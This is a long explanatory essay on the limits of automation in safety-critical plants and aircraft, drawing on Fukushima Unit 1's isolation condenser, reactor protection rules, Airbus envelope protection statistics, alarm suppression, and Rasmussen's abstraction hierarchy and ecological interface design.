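In their setting, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator gives a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. The measure of variation is entropy, −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. A regulator is simple if it contains no unnecessary randomness. A regulator that is both successful and simple always gives the same response to the same state, so *r* is a function of *s*.

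Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one with the more common outcome would reduce the variation in outcomes, so the regulator is not fully successful. If they lead to the same outcome, the switching is unnecessary and the regulator could be simpler.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The tank controller above meets the conditions if all eight surpluses are equally likely, yet it drains one litre whether the surplus is 1 or 5, so its responses do not match the tank's states one for one. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) calls the claim false if "making a model" means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. On this reading, the proof supports only the claim that the best regulator behaves as if it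 had first worked out the system's state and then chosen a response, whether or not it does so internally. Even for this weaker claim, johnswentworth finds shortcomings in the proof. The definition of success is also odd, since a controller that wrecked the plant in exactly the same way every time would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

Vicente and Rasmussen rely on the broader reading, that every good controller is or contains a model of its system, explicitly or implicitly. The weaker result is enough to explain the difficulty with automation. A controller pairs states with responses, and its designers chose those pairs for a system that behaves in a certain way. A fault changes that behavior, so a response that used to be right may now be wrong. For example, after a pipe breaks, opening a valve may no longer raise the pressure. The theorem gives no way to tell whether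 a particular response is still right.

### Why designers cannot list every failure

Working out the right response to every combination of failures in advance is impractical because there are too many combinations. A system with 100 components has 100 possible single failures, 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700 triples. At one hour of analysis each, the triples would take one engineer about 80 years of full-time work.

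Analysts therefore leave out the combinations they consider too unlikely. Suppose each component runs for 1,000 days on average before it fails, and someone repairs it within a day. It is then out of order about one day in a thousand. If failures are independent, the chance that three particular components are out at once is about one in a billion. The chance that any three are out at once is still only about one in 6,000, so it seems reasonable to consider no combinations larger than pairs.

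Rasmussen explains in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that such figures can mislead because they depend on a large plant's several lines of defence failing independently. But a single flood can disable all the equipment in a basement.

Backups can also hide failures. In a plant with spare equipment, a single fault usually has no visible effect, so it may remain unnoticed. If the same components go unrepaired for 100 days after failing, each is out of order one-eleventh of the time, and the chance that three particular ones are out together rises from one in a billion to one in 1,331.

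Rasmussen regards a risk analysis as a theoretical construct that derives a numerical estimate of risk from a model of the plant and assumptions about how people will run and maintain it. Those assumptions are in effect the conditions for safe operation, and he thinks the operating company should check that they hold throughout the plant's life. In practice, finding the hazards depends on the analyst's experience and imagination, the assumptions are hard to spell out, and the analysis documents are of little use to the people running the plant. Managers and staff also keep looking for cheaper and easier ways to work. Because breaking one safety condition usually has no visible effect, they can gradually take a plant out of its design envelope without anyone noticing.

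### What stops people from changing it during an event

Operators who realize that one of the automation's assumptions has failed usually have no control for correcting it. The A330's pilots could ignore the automation or work around it, but they had no switch to indicate that the plane was in the air and make the computer use the angle sensors' readings.

They may also not know why the rule is there. Rasmussen and Goodstein point out that in smaller systems operators learn the reasons for a function by seeing it work. In a large plant, many safety functions exist for events so rare that an operator may never see one. A crew deciding whether to overrule an interlock may therefore not know which danger it guards against, and so may be unable to judge whether that danger is present.

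Operators may have very little time to find the reasons. Air France 447 hit the water less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

Changing the software itself takes far longer than any emergency lasts. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) gives the reliability required of an aircraft as about one failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so test flights cannot demonstrate it. Approval has to rest on an analysis of one particular version, and a new version needs new evidence. Sifakis says that manufacturers stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. Manufacturers do revise approved software, so he overstates the difficulty when he describes a certified aircraft as a product that cannot be modified. But when Boeing had to correct the flight control software of the 737 MAX after two crashes, American regulators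 kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to approve.

Some of these obstacles are deliberate, although barriers against crew error also block crews when they are right. Nothing prevented the crew at Three Mile Island from cutting the emergency injection, which they did because they misread the plant. An interlock that delays the reversers after a light touchdown also prevents a pilot from deploying them in the air. Slow approval keeps a hurried correction for one problem from introducing another across a whole fleet.

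### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

All of these difficulties occurred together on 11 March 2011 at the oldest reactor of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The fullest account is *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the interim report by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

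An isolation condenser cools a reactor that has been cut off from its turbine. Steam from the reactor condenses in tubes that run through a tank of water, then flows back without a pump. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* explains that the steam line is normally open and the return line is normally shut. A high-pressure signal opens the return line. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours.

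Unit 1 had two of these condensers, A and B. Each had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the sealed vessel around the reactor) and two outside it. A broken pipe outside the containment could release radioactive steam, so the designers added a circuit to detect a break and close all four valves.

The detector compared the pressures on the outside and inside of a bend in the pipe. A break makes steam rush through the pipe, which increases the difference. If the ratio went above three, a circuit that normally carried direct current opened, cutting the current to a relay, which then started the valve motors. The relay responded to any loss of current, so a flooded power panel had the same effect as a broken pipe.

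Closing the pipes is a reasonable choice if only the detector fails, because the plant can no longer detect a break and the crew can cool the reactor some other way. On 11 March, the flood that cut off the detector's power also disabled the other ways of cooling.

#### How the valves closed

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The reactor shut down, the emergency generators started, and both condensers came on automatically at 14:52. At about 15:03 the crew stopped them, because the reactor seemed to be cooling faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour. They then used condenser A alone, opening and closing its return valve, 3A, to control the pressure. All of this followed the procedures. At about 15:37 the tsunami knocked out the unit's AC power, and the unit lost its DC power at nearly the same time.

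The final positions of the valves depended on the order in which three power supplies failed. The detector used one DC supply, the motors of the outer valves used another, and the motors of the inner valves used AC. A valve takes 20 to 30 seconds to close. If the AC supply had failed before the detector, the inner valves would have stayed open. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) concludes that the detector appears to have failed first, and that the inner valves closed most of the way before their motors stopped. It calls the shutdown of the condenser an unanticipated side effect of the fail-safe logic. A complete list of failed components would not have been enough to predict the shutdown, because the same three failures in another order leave the valves in different positions.

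Nobody can be certain until someone inspects the inner valves, but the water left in the tanks supports this account. In October 2011, condenser A's tank was still about 65 per cent full, compared with the usual 80, although nobody had refilled it. If the condenser had been cooling the reactor properly, much more water would have boiled away. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves were almost completely closed. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on a TEPCO study, adds that hydrogen build-up might have played a part.

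The fail-safe logic was only one reason the condenser was off. The reactor's pressure had just begun to rise when the power failed, so the Investigation Committee infers that the crew had already closed valve 3A as part of their normal cycle. The crew could reopen 3A once a little battery power returned, but they could not open the inner valves without AC power because the handwheels were inside the containment. The designers had chosen AC motors for those valves because they withstand the heat and pressure of an accident better than DC motors.

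#### What the crew could tell

Every valve lamp on the panel was dark, so the lamps could not show whether valve 3A was open or closed, and the crew could not remember how they had left it. None of them had used the condenser before that day or thought of the fail-safe logic. The emergency procedures assumed working instruments and controls, and covered only accidents that began inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis.

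Operators could get some information without the control panel. The control room's pressure indicators needed a 24-volt supply, but *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, describes mechanical gauges in the reactor building that needed no electricity. The condenser's tank also had a level gauge. Operators set out to read it, but at about 17:50 they turned back at the building's doors because their radiation meter had gone off the scale. A working condenser also blows steam noisily out of two vents in the wall, as older colleagues had told some of the crew. Nobody thought to look for the steam until after 18:00, and then they looked from a place where they could not see the vents.

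Another clue came from a water-level gauge that started working again at 16:42. Over the next 14 minutes, its reading fell by 60 centimetres. The crew began to suspect the condenser and prepared a diesel-driven fire pump. At 17:15, engineers in the site's emergency centre calculated that the top of the fuel would be exposed in about an hour, but nobody there connected this with the condenser.

At 18:18 the crew noticed that two lamps were lit again, showing that 3A and another outer valve, 2A, were closed. They never closed 2A in normal operation, so they realized that the fail-safe logic might have done it. They opened both valves in case the inner ones were still partly open. They saw only a little steam, and then none. Fearing that the tank was running dry and that the pipes might burst, they closed 3A at 18:25. The emergency centre did not learn of this and continued to think the condenser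 was working. According to the National Research Council, the control room took about three hours to understand that the condenser was not working, and the emergency centre took about eight.

The *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) of the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations blames this misjudgement for delays in injecting water and venting the containment. Fresh water reached the reactor system only at 05:46 the next morning, and a hydrogen explosion blew apart the top of the building that afternoon. The committee thought it too early to judge whether faster action would have prevented the explosion. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* claims more confidently that a working condenser would soon have brought the situation under control. That seems optimistic, since the tank needed refilling after six to eight hours,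 but a working condenser would at least have given the crew that much time.

#### Whether anyone could have changed the logic

Setting a valve's switch to "fully open" would have helped, because the detector could close the valve only when the switch was set to "auto", its usual position. But someone would have had to turn the switch before the power failed, knowing that a power failure would close the valves, and doing so would also have removed the protection against a real break. After a closing signal, the valves stayed shut until someone pressed a reset button, and a second button if the signal came from a real pressure difference. These buttons kept the valves from reopening onto a broken pipe, but they did not work without power.

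Some disagreement remains about whether the pipes were intact. A separate inquiry by Japan's parliament considered a small leak possible, partly because, as TEPCO reports, contract workers had noticed water in the condenser room. The Investigation Committee considers a serious break very unlikely. If the detector had registered a break, it would have prevented the condensers from starting at 14:52, and afterwards the reactor's pressure rose and fell as the crew opened and closed the valve. If a pipe had broken, closing the valves would have been the right response.

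At Unit 2, the valves of a different cooling system stayed where they were when the power failed. On the first evening, the emergency centre worried more about Unit 2 than about Unit 1, but Unit 2's system ran for almost three days with nobody able to monitor or control it. It was running partly by luck. It had stopped automatically at 15:28, and the crew restarted it at about 15:39, two minutes before the unit lost its AC power. If they had been slower, the same design would have left it off.

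## The case for anticipating more and enforcing the limits automatically

The engineers who design reactor protection systems and flight controls know that automation can fail badly outside its design envelope. Many of them conclude that designers should enlarge the envelope and let machines enforce its limits.

Advocates of automatic limits argue that some failures happen too fast for anyone to respond. A large break in a coolant pipe can drain most of the water from a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island in under a minute. Crews also make more mistakes just after a failure begins, when alarms are sounding and nobody yet knows why. At Three Mile Island, the automatic injection would have protected the core if the crew had left it alone. And once an accident has revealed a dangerous state, designers can provide for it in every later machine, while each new crew has to learn about it.

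Aviation is a good example of this kind of learning. Crews used to fly sound aircraft into hillsides they had not seen, so engineers built a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, the rate of such fatal accidents is 87 per cent lower for third-generation jets than for second-generation ones. Airbus credits this device, electronic cockpit displays and navigation computers for the drop.

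### Reactor protection and the 30-minute rule

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as pressure and temperature with fixed limits. If a measurement passes its limit, the system shuts the reactor down and, where necessary, starts emergency cooling. A common arrangement has four separate sets of sensors and acts when any two of them register a value beyond the limit, so the shutdown fails only if at least three sets fail to respond. If each set fails one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance of that is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million. One faulty set also cannot shut the plant down by itself.

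Designers must also decide how long the plant has to stay safe without help from its operators. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets this period at about 30 minutes for the faults a plant is designed to withstand. Operators may act during that time, but the safety analysis may not rely on them, which engineers call taking no credit for operator action.

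In a hypothetical example of the rule, a tank supplies two tonnes of emergency cooling water a minute, and an operator must eventually open a valve to a second tank. The reactor needs the cooling from minute 0, and an alarm sounds at minute 1. ONR counts the 30 minutes from the alarm, so the analysis may assume that the operator starts work at minute 31. If opening the valve takes nine minutes, the first tank has to last 40 minutes, so it must hold at least 80 tonnes.

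If trials show that crews understand the fault within 12 minutes, the designer still has to allow 30, which leaves an 18-minute safety margin. If they need 35 minutes, the designer has to allow 35, and the tank must hold 90 tonnes.

The rule is mainly a way of making designers install large enough equipment. ONR says the figure rests on the premise that errors are most likely immediately after an event begins and become less likely as operators have time to think, not on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Bainbridge (1983) provides some indirect support in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper better known for criticizing automation. She reports that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, time that an operator who has to act at once doesn't have.

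Regulators differ on the details. The association of Western European nuclear regulators (WENRA) counts its 30 minutes from the event that starts the trouble, which gives operators less time if the alarm comes late. ONR also cites an IAEA guide that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

Under ONR's guidance, operators should also be unable to switch off or turn down a safety system while it is working correctly and the signal that started it persists. They should still be able to start a safety system themselves and to step in if it fails. This restriction would probably have prevented the crew at Three Mile Island from cutting the injection, because the reactor's pressure stayed low enough to keep the start signal active.

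Some simple tasks do not need the 30 minutes. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already paying attention to the load and only has to stop the crane. The rule also does not apply to severe accidents, which lie beyond the design basis. Operators know these accidents only from exercises and simulators of limited realism, so ONR advises inspectors to treat any claim that operators will act early with considerable caution.

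### How envelope protection works

Nobody can shut an airliner down in flight, so designers limit what the pilot can make it do. This is possible in a fly-by-wire aircraft, where the pilot's movements reach the control surfaces as electrical signals that a computer can change. The main limits on an Airbus A330 with its flaps retracted are:

| Quantity | Limit in normal mode | After the computers reject the airspeeds |
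|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 2.5 times normal weight | Limit remains |
| Bank angle | 67° | No limit |
| Nose angle | 30° up, 15° down | No limit |
| Angle of attack | Slightly below the stall | No limit |
| Speed | Slightly above the maximum operating speed | No limit |

The bank limit matches the load limit. In a level turn, the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 67° that is about 2.6 times the weight, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit. The structure must carry 50 per cent more than that limit, or 3.75 times normal weight, in case a gust adds to the load the pilot commands.

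Stall protection changes what the stick commands. Normally, pulling the stick back commands a load factor. Once the angle of attack passes a first threshold, the stick commands an angle of attack instead. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to the threshold angle. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers hold the maximum permitted angle, and they normally call for full engine thrust before the aircraft reaches it.

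Designers consider enforcing the limit automatically safer than leaving the pilot to find it. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back and get nearly all the lift the wings can provide. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot would have to feel for the edge of the stall and might pull too little or too much.

Envelope protection also meets one of Bainbridge's recommendations. Unless an operator's actions must follow a set sequence, she advises designers to put checks on the effects of those actions, because such checks make no assumptions about how the operator achieves the effects. A limit on the angle of attack, for example, leaves the pilot free to choose any manoeuvre that stays below the stall.

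These limits depend on the sensors. A wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the computers need a valid airspeed to set that limit. They get the load factor from accelerometers inside the aircraft, which ice cannot block. This is why the A330 keeps its load limit when it loses its airspeeds, as it did on Air France 447. Airbus calls this degraded mode "alternate law". After further failures the aircraft can go into "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the stick and the computers impose no limits.

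Dropping a limit is a deliberate choice, since a computer that wrongly calculated that the aircraft was about to stall would push the nose down against the pilot's wishes. But pilots then lose the protection just when their instruments are failing. The computers can also enforce a limit based on a false reading if two angle sensors freeze in the same position and outvote a third that works.

### Suppressing alarms according to plant state

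Anticipating more events can create problems, as the history of alarms shows. In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and panel space, so engineers added them sparingly. Once computers made alarms almost free, installers routinely set them at 20 and 80 per cent of an instrument's range, and managers added another after each operating mistake, until operators had more alarms than they could read.

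The American standard ISA-18.2 and the closely related international standard IEC 62682 give guideline rates for each operator:

| Measure | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Average rate, likely to be acceptable | About 1 alarm in 10 minutes |
| Average rate, at most manageable | About 2 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Share of time in a flood | Under about 1 per cent |

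At the acceptable rate, the first 100 alarms at Three Mile Island would have taken more than 16 hours to arrive.

Engineers can reduce the number by defining the states a piece of equipment can be in and deciding which alarms require action in each. For a simple water pump, the result might look like this:

| Alarm | Pump switched off | First 30 seconds after starting | Pump running |
|---|---|---|---|
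| Low flow | Suppressed | Suppressed | Active |
| Motor stopped | Suppressed | Active | Active |
| Water on the floor | Active | Active | Active |

The computer has to infer the state correctly. If it checked only whether the motor was running, it would treat a broken-down pump as one that was switched off, and would hide both alarms that could report the breakdown. Designers can prevent this by having it also check whether anyone gave a command to stop, and keep the alarms active if the motor stops without one. The water alarm is active in every state because a leak needs attention whether or not the pump is running. The computer can also log suppressed alarms so that a crew unsure of the state can look them up.

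### Accident rates by aircraft generation

The best-known statistical evidence for automatic limits comes from Airbus, which sorts jets into four generations. The third introduced electronic cockpit displays and navigation computers. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, has fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) gives fourth-generation aircraft a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the third generation. Envelope protection should matter most for accidents in which the crew loses control in flight. For these accidents, Airbus reports a fatal accident rate 91 per cent lower for the fourth generation than for the third, and no fatal fourth-generation accidents in the past decade. The 91 per cent figure must cover a longer period, since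 a rate of zero would be 100 per cent lower. The past decade also excludes Air France 447.

Airbus has an interest in the result, because it makes many of the fourth-generation aircraft and promotes envelope protection as a safety feature. It took its accident data from official reports and industry databases as well as its own records. Its loss-of-control category excludes accidents caused mainly by the failure of a system or component, which affects the comparison because a crash that began with a faulty sensor might be counted elsewhere. Airbus also left out the crash of a Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

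One more accident would noticeably change such small numbers. The fourth generation had made about 293 million flights by the end of 2025, so even if all of them had taken place in the past ten years, a rate of 0.04 per million would mean only about 12 fatal accidents.

The generations also differ in more than envelope protection. Fourth-generation aircraft tend to be younger, and they inherited the third generation's displays and ground-proximity warnings. In the past decade, they have had no fatal accidents in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. Envelope protection can help a crew climb away from a hillside, but it does not warn them that the hillside is there, so other improvements must explain much of that record.

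Flying has become safer across the industry too. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that the fatal accident rate fell by more than a third, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. It credits global standards and cooperation based on safety data. Fourth-generation aircraft made up a growing share of the fleet in those years, so their effect is hard to separate from that of standards and cooperation.

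Envelope protection probably prevents accidents. The reported difference is greater for loss of control, which the protection targets, than for all fatal accidents, where the rate is about two-thirds lower. How much of the 91 per cent difference the protection explains is unknown. The figures also cannot show whether a limit should be absolute, because the fourth generation includes Boeing's 777 and 787, whose pilots can exceed the limits by applying more force.

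### Nuclear design beyond the original design basis

Designers of nuclear plants have to anticipate natural events as well as equipment failures. *10 CFR 50 App A*, part of the US federal regulations, requires them to consider the most severe natural events reported for the site and its surroundings, and to add a margin for the limited accuracy, quantity and time span of the records.

That margin has to cover events that may be missing from the historical record. A flood that occurs once in 1,000 years on average has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a 100-year record (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). It still has about a 4 per cent chance of occurring during a plant's 40 years of operation.

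International rules now also require designers to provide for design extension conditions, which the IAEA added to its standard in 2012. The 2000 version had placed core-melt accidents outside the design basis, according to a presentation on how the standard had changed (IAEA, 2014). Regulators also applied design extension to plants already running. WENRA's *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors* (2013), an update prompted by Fukushima, sets separate requirements for a reactor's "design basis envelope" and its "design extension".

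The IAEA's 2024 guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* describes two groups of these conditions. In the first, the fuel stays largely intact. Examples are a station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators, and a disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should. Designers have to add equipment for such cases or show that existing safety systems can cope. Where possible, the added equipment should work on a different principle from the original, so that the same cause does not disable both.

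In the second group, the core melts. Designers have to show that the containment can survive this, for instance because operators can cool the atmosphere inside it or release gas through filters before the pressure gets too high. Some accidents would release so much radioactive material, or release it so early, that evacuation and other measures could not protect people properly. Designers have to "practically eliminate" these accidents, which means making them physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

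Engineers have to make pessimistic assumptions throughout when they analyse design basis accidents, but they may use their best estimates for design extension conditions, where the equipment may also belong to a lower safety class. This makes it practical to cover more accidents, but with less certainty about each one. The IAEA still asks for enough margin to avoid "cliff edges", points at which a slightly worse event would have far worse results.

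The new rules rely partly on automation, but they also require plants to have features that let people connect mobile power supplies and cooling equipment. A portable generator is useful whether a tsunami, a fire or some other event cut off the power, so designers do not have to predict the cause. But somebody has to bring it to the plant, connect it and decide what to power first.

### When the designers are wrong

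Critics object that designers make mistakes too, and that each new rule adds assumptions that may fail. Bainbridge calls designer errors a potentially major source of operating problems. She adds that people who have collected data on these errors are reluctant to publish it because the figures are hard to interpret. The rule that silenced the A330's stall warning and the circuit that closed the condenser valves at Fukushima were both attempts to handle a problem that designers had anticipated.

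Rules can also conflict, as the landing test and the approach-speed rule did at Warsaw. Adding one rule to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs to check.

Rasmussen and Goodstein raise a related objection to building the designer's diagnosis into procedures and alarm analysis. They warn that such systems may give operators trivial answers in common situations and wrong answers in rare ones. Operators who notice this will lose confidence in the advice, even when it is right.

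Protection engineers can reply that even these critics want automatic protection for the fastest failures. Rasmussen and Goodstein accept it where people would be too slow or the consequences too serious. Bainbridge says that failures that develop within a few seconds, as can happen in a pressurized water reactor, need a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant.

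This concession covers much less time than ONR's 30 minutes. For somewhat slower failures, Bainbridge suggests operators could gain time with responses practised until they become automatic. This works only if designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category in training. She considers manual shutdown workable where operators can safely leave the process for several minutes while they find out what is happening.

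Designers should therefore decide how far to extend automatic protection based partly on how much the protection has to infer. Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction whatever caused the problem, and a limit on the angle of attack prevents a stall whether the pilot pulled back by mistake or to avoid a mountain. Both need working sensors but no diagnosis. Closing the condenser valves at Fukushima was the right response only if a pipe had broken, and suppressing a low-flow alarm is right only if the computer has identified the plant's state correctly. Adding more responses that depend on a diagnosis creates more opportunities for the automation to act on a wrong one.

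## The case for letting operators complete the design

When an automatic response depends on a diagnosis, designers have to make that diagnosis before the fault occurs, while operators can make a new one at the time if they have the means. Rasmussen and Goodstein build their proposals on this difference. They argue that because designers cannot foresee every disturbance, operators will sometimes have to complete the design for the case in front of them. Designers should therefore share their design tools with operators, including their models of the plant, their methods of calculation and their reasons for building it as they did. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought the computers of 1987 could already store all of this.

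### Why operators need reasons

The reasons for a design, which manuals seldom give, matter most when a crew is thinking about defeating an interlock.

Suppose an interlock stops a cooling pump when the water in its supply tank falls below one metre, and a crew in an emergency wants to keep the pump running. If the designer chose one metre because the pump draws in air below that level and would be destroyed within an hour, the crew may decide that an hour of cooling is worth losing the pump. But if the last metre of water is a reserve for fighting fires, the crew has to weigh the need for cooling against the risk of a fire. The wiring and the gauge reading are the same in both cases, so the crew cannot know what they would be giving up unless they know why the designer chose that limit.

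Plants had makeshift ways to supply such reasons, for example by keeping technical supervisors on call. The nuclear industry also had resident advisers and technical support centres. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted the reasons available in the control room itself, and suggested a computer program to collect them.

Operators need this background even when they have a written procedure. Someone can follow the steps without knowing what each one should do to the plant. If he opens the wrong valve, the procedure won't alert him. Rasmussen and Goodstein cite research showing that the information needed to carry out a procedure is typically not enough to notice and correct errors.

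### Facts, advice and orders

Designers can communicate with operators in several ways, ranging from plain facts to orders. For the leaking tank described earlier, whose controller hides a leak by letting in more water, the computer could display any of these messages:

- **Fact:** Inflow exceeds outflow by 1 litre a second, and the level is steady.
- **Advice:** Look for a leak.
- **Instruction:** If there is a leak, shut the outlet and inspect the tank.
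- **Order:** Shut the outlet now.

The fact holds whether the tank has a hole or someone has connected an extra pipe, provided the meters work. If the cause were an unrecorded pipe, the advice would waste time and the order would cut off the customers needlessly. A designer can display the balance of inflow and outflow without guessing the cause in advance, which writing advice or orders would require.

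Rasmussen and Goodstein also prefer neutral information, such as a statement that two flows differ, because it leaves no doubt about who decides. Advice and instructions imply something about authority as well as about the plant, so an operator may not know whether he is free to ignore a recommendation or who will be blamed if he does.

They describe how a computer could produce such statements. It would check the sensors against one another, against the known characteristics of the equipment and against physical relationships, such as that between steam temperature and pressure. It would then work out whether mass and energy balance in each part of the plant. Records from routine operation would supply the normal values. If something no longer balanced, the computer would flag that part of the plant without recommending any action. Operators could check the result against symptoms they knew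 from experience and would set the priorities themselves.

The computer would also help with planning. For each function the plant needs, such as supplying water to a boiler, it would show which combinations of pumps, pipes and valves could provide it and which of them were out of service. The stored procedures would be named after functions instead of accidents. A crew that had lost its usual water supply could then look up how to establish another without first identifying the accident. The computer could even carry out the steps automatically. This part of the scheme depends on accurate information about the positions of valves and switches, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not have for their relief valve.

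### Searching for a fault nobody has listed

Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, explain why comparison with normal operation can work for unforeseen faults. They distinguish two ways to diagnose a plant. A symptomatic search compares current readings with stored patterns that known faults produce. It is fast, but a fault with no stored pattern will match nothing or, worse, the wrong pattern. A topographic search compares each part of the plant with how it should be working and narrows down where they differ. This requires a description of normal operation but no list of faults.

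A topographic search does not lead to a ready-made remedy. A crew that knows water is disappearing between two meters may still have to work out a plan on the spot.

People and computers are good at different parts of this work. An expert usually starts with familiar symptoms and switches to a careful topographic search if the symptoms seem unreliable. That search takes a lot of memory and inference, which a computer can supply. Rasmussen and Lind suggest that a computer should work in the opposite order, searching systematically for as long as the measurements allow and then asking the operator for information it cannot obtain itself, such as where someone recently made a repair. In complex emergencies, they would let the operator and computer alternate between the roles of decision maker and monitor.

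### The abstraction hierarchy

A description of normal operation can be very general ("the plant supplies electricity") or very detailed ("this valve is half open"). Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy arranges such descriptions in levels, from the purposes of a system down to its physical parts. Each level covers the whole system. For industrial processes there are usually five levels, shown here for the tank ten minutes after the leak begins:

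| Level | What it describes | The tank | At minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying customers with 10 L/s | Supply is normal |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass and energy | Contents change by inflow minus outflow | 1 L/s is missing |
| Generalized function | Standard processes | Filling, storing and delivering water | Filling at 11 L/s, delivering at 10 |
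| Physical function | Components, their settings and connections | Inflow valve, tank, outlet pipe | Valve is open wider than usual |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | A steel tank in a basement | The floor is wet |

The levels are linked by means and ends. From any level, an operator can look up to find out why something is there and down to find out how it works. The inflow valve is there to fill the tank, which keeps the water in balance so that customers have a supply. Looking down from the customers' supply, the operator can see that a second tank, if there is one, could also provide it.

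Each part of the hierarchy exists to serve something above it, and faults spread upwards. A hole in the steel upsets storage, then the water balance and finally the supply. Rasmussen and Goodstein advise operators to start at the top in an emergency, asking first whether the plant must move to a safer state, then whether other equipment can take over the lost function. Finding the broken part generally comes last, unless the crew needs to know the cause to understand what is happening. The tank's operator would make sure of the supply before looking for the hole.

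Vicente and Rasmussen argue that this arrangement also suits the way people solve problems. Someone repairing a television can first establish that the power supply has failed and then ignore every component not connected with it. A list of parts sorted by location would not narrow the search this way, because neighbouring parts may serve different purposes. Studies of chess players, programmers and electronics technicians found that their reasoning could be mapped onto such levels, usually starting near the top.

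### Ecological interface design

Most control rooms showed little of this hierarchy. Designers typically gave each sensor its own indicator and left operators to combine the readings in their heads. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) illustrates the difficulty with a person who has to tie a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms. Fifteen meters show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe in three dimensions, but it would be hard to tell from them that a lace had broken.

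They proposed ecological interface design, a method for displaying both the readings and the relationships between them. "Ecological" refers to a school of psychology that studies how people and animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. The designer works out the constraints that govern a process and draws them so that operators can see whether each one holds.

Constraints include physical laws, how the equipment is connected and the purposes of the system. In a tank that doesn't leak, for example, the contents change only by the difference between inflow and outflow. A fault breaks at least one constraint that holds in normal operation. Because nobody can know in advance which one, Vicente and Rasmussen want the display to cover all the constraints that matter to the system's goals. It must also show every variable in each of them, since an operator who sees only the inflow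 cannot tell whether the tank's constraint holds.

The method has three principles, each of which supports a different kind of behaviour:

- **Skill**, or practised movement that needs little thought. Operators should be able to act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a marker to open a valve, and should see small actions grouped into larger ones.
- **Rules**, by which a familiar cue prompts a familiar action. Each cue should correspond to one constraint of the process, so that it keeps its meaning in unusual conditions.
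- **Knowledge**, or reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. The display should show the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators do not have to keep the whole system in their heads.

The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island was a cue that lost its meaning in unusual conditions. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap, because people apply a rule that has always worked without knowing the conditions it depends on. They think the display should have shown the operators directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point at that pressure. The crew could then have recognized that a high pressurizer level might not mean the cooling circuit was full.

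#### Turning an equation into a picture

Vicente and Rasmussen applied the method to DURESS, a simulated plant for laboratory research. Operators use six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep two reservoirs at 40 °C and 20 °C while meeting a changing demand for water. Either of two supply lines can feed either reservoir, so changing one reservoir's supply can affect the other's.

For each reservoir, the rate at which the volume *V* changes is

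d*V*/d*t* = (*W*ᵢ − *W*ₒ) / *ρ*,

where *W*ᵢ and *W*ₒ are the masses of water flowing in and out each second and *ρ* is the density of water. The display turns this equation into a funnel. A bar along the top shows the inflow, a bar along the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins their ends. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay the same. If the top bar is longer, the line leans one way and the volume should rise, and the more the line leans, the faster the rise. A second funnel does the same for energy.

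Temperature depends on both energy and volume, so Vicente and Rasmussen placed a third drawing between the funnels. A sloping line converts the stored energy into a temperature, and its slope changes with the volume. If the temperature drifts unexpectedly and the slope has changed, the trouble lies in the flow of water. If the slope has not changed, the operator can concentrate on energy and check whether the heater, the incoming water or the outflow is responsible. A blocked valve is also easy to find, because its marker is at open while its flow bar is at zero.

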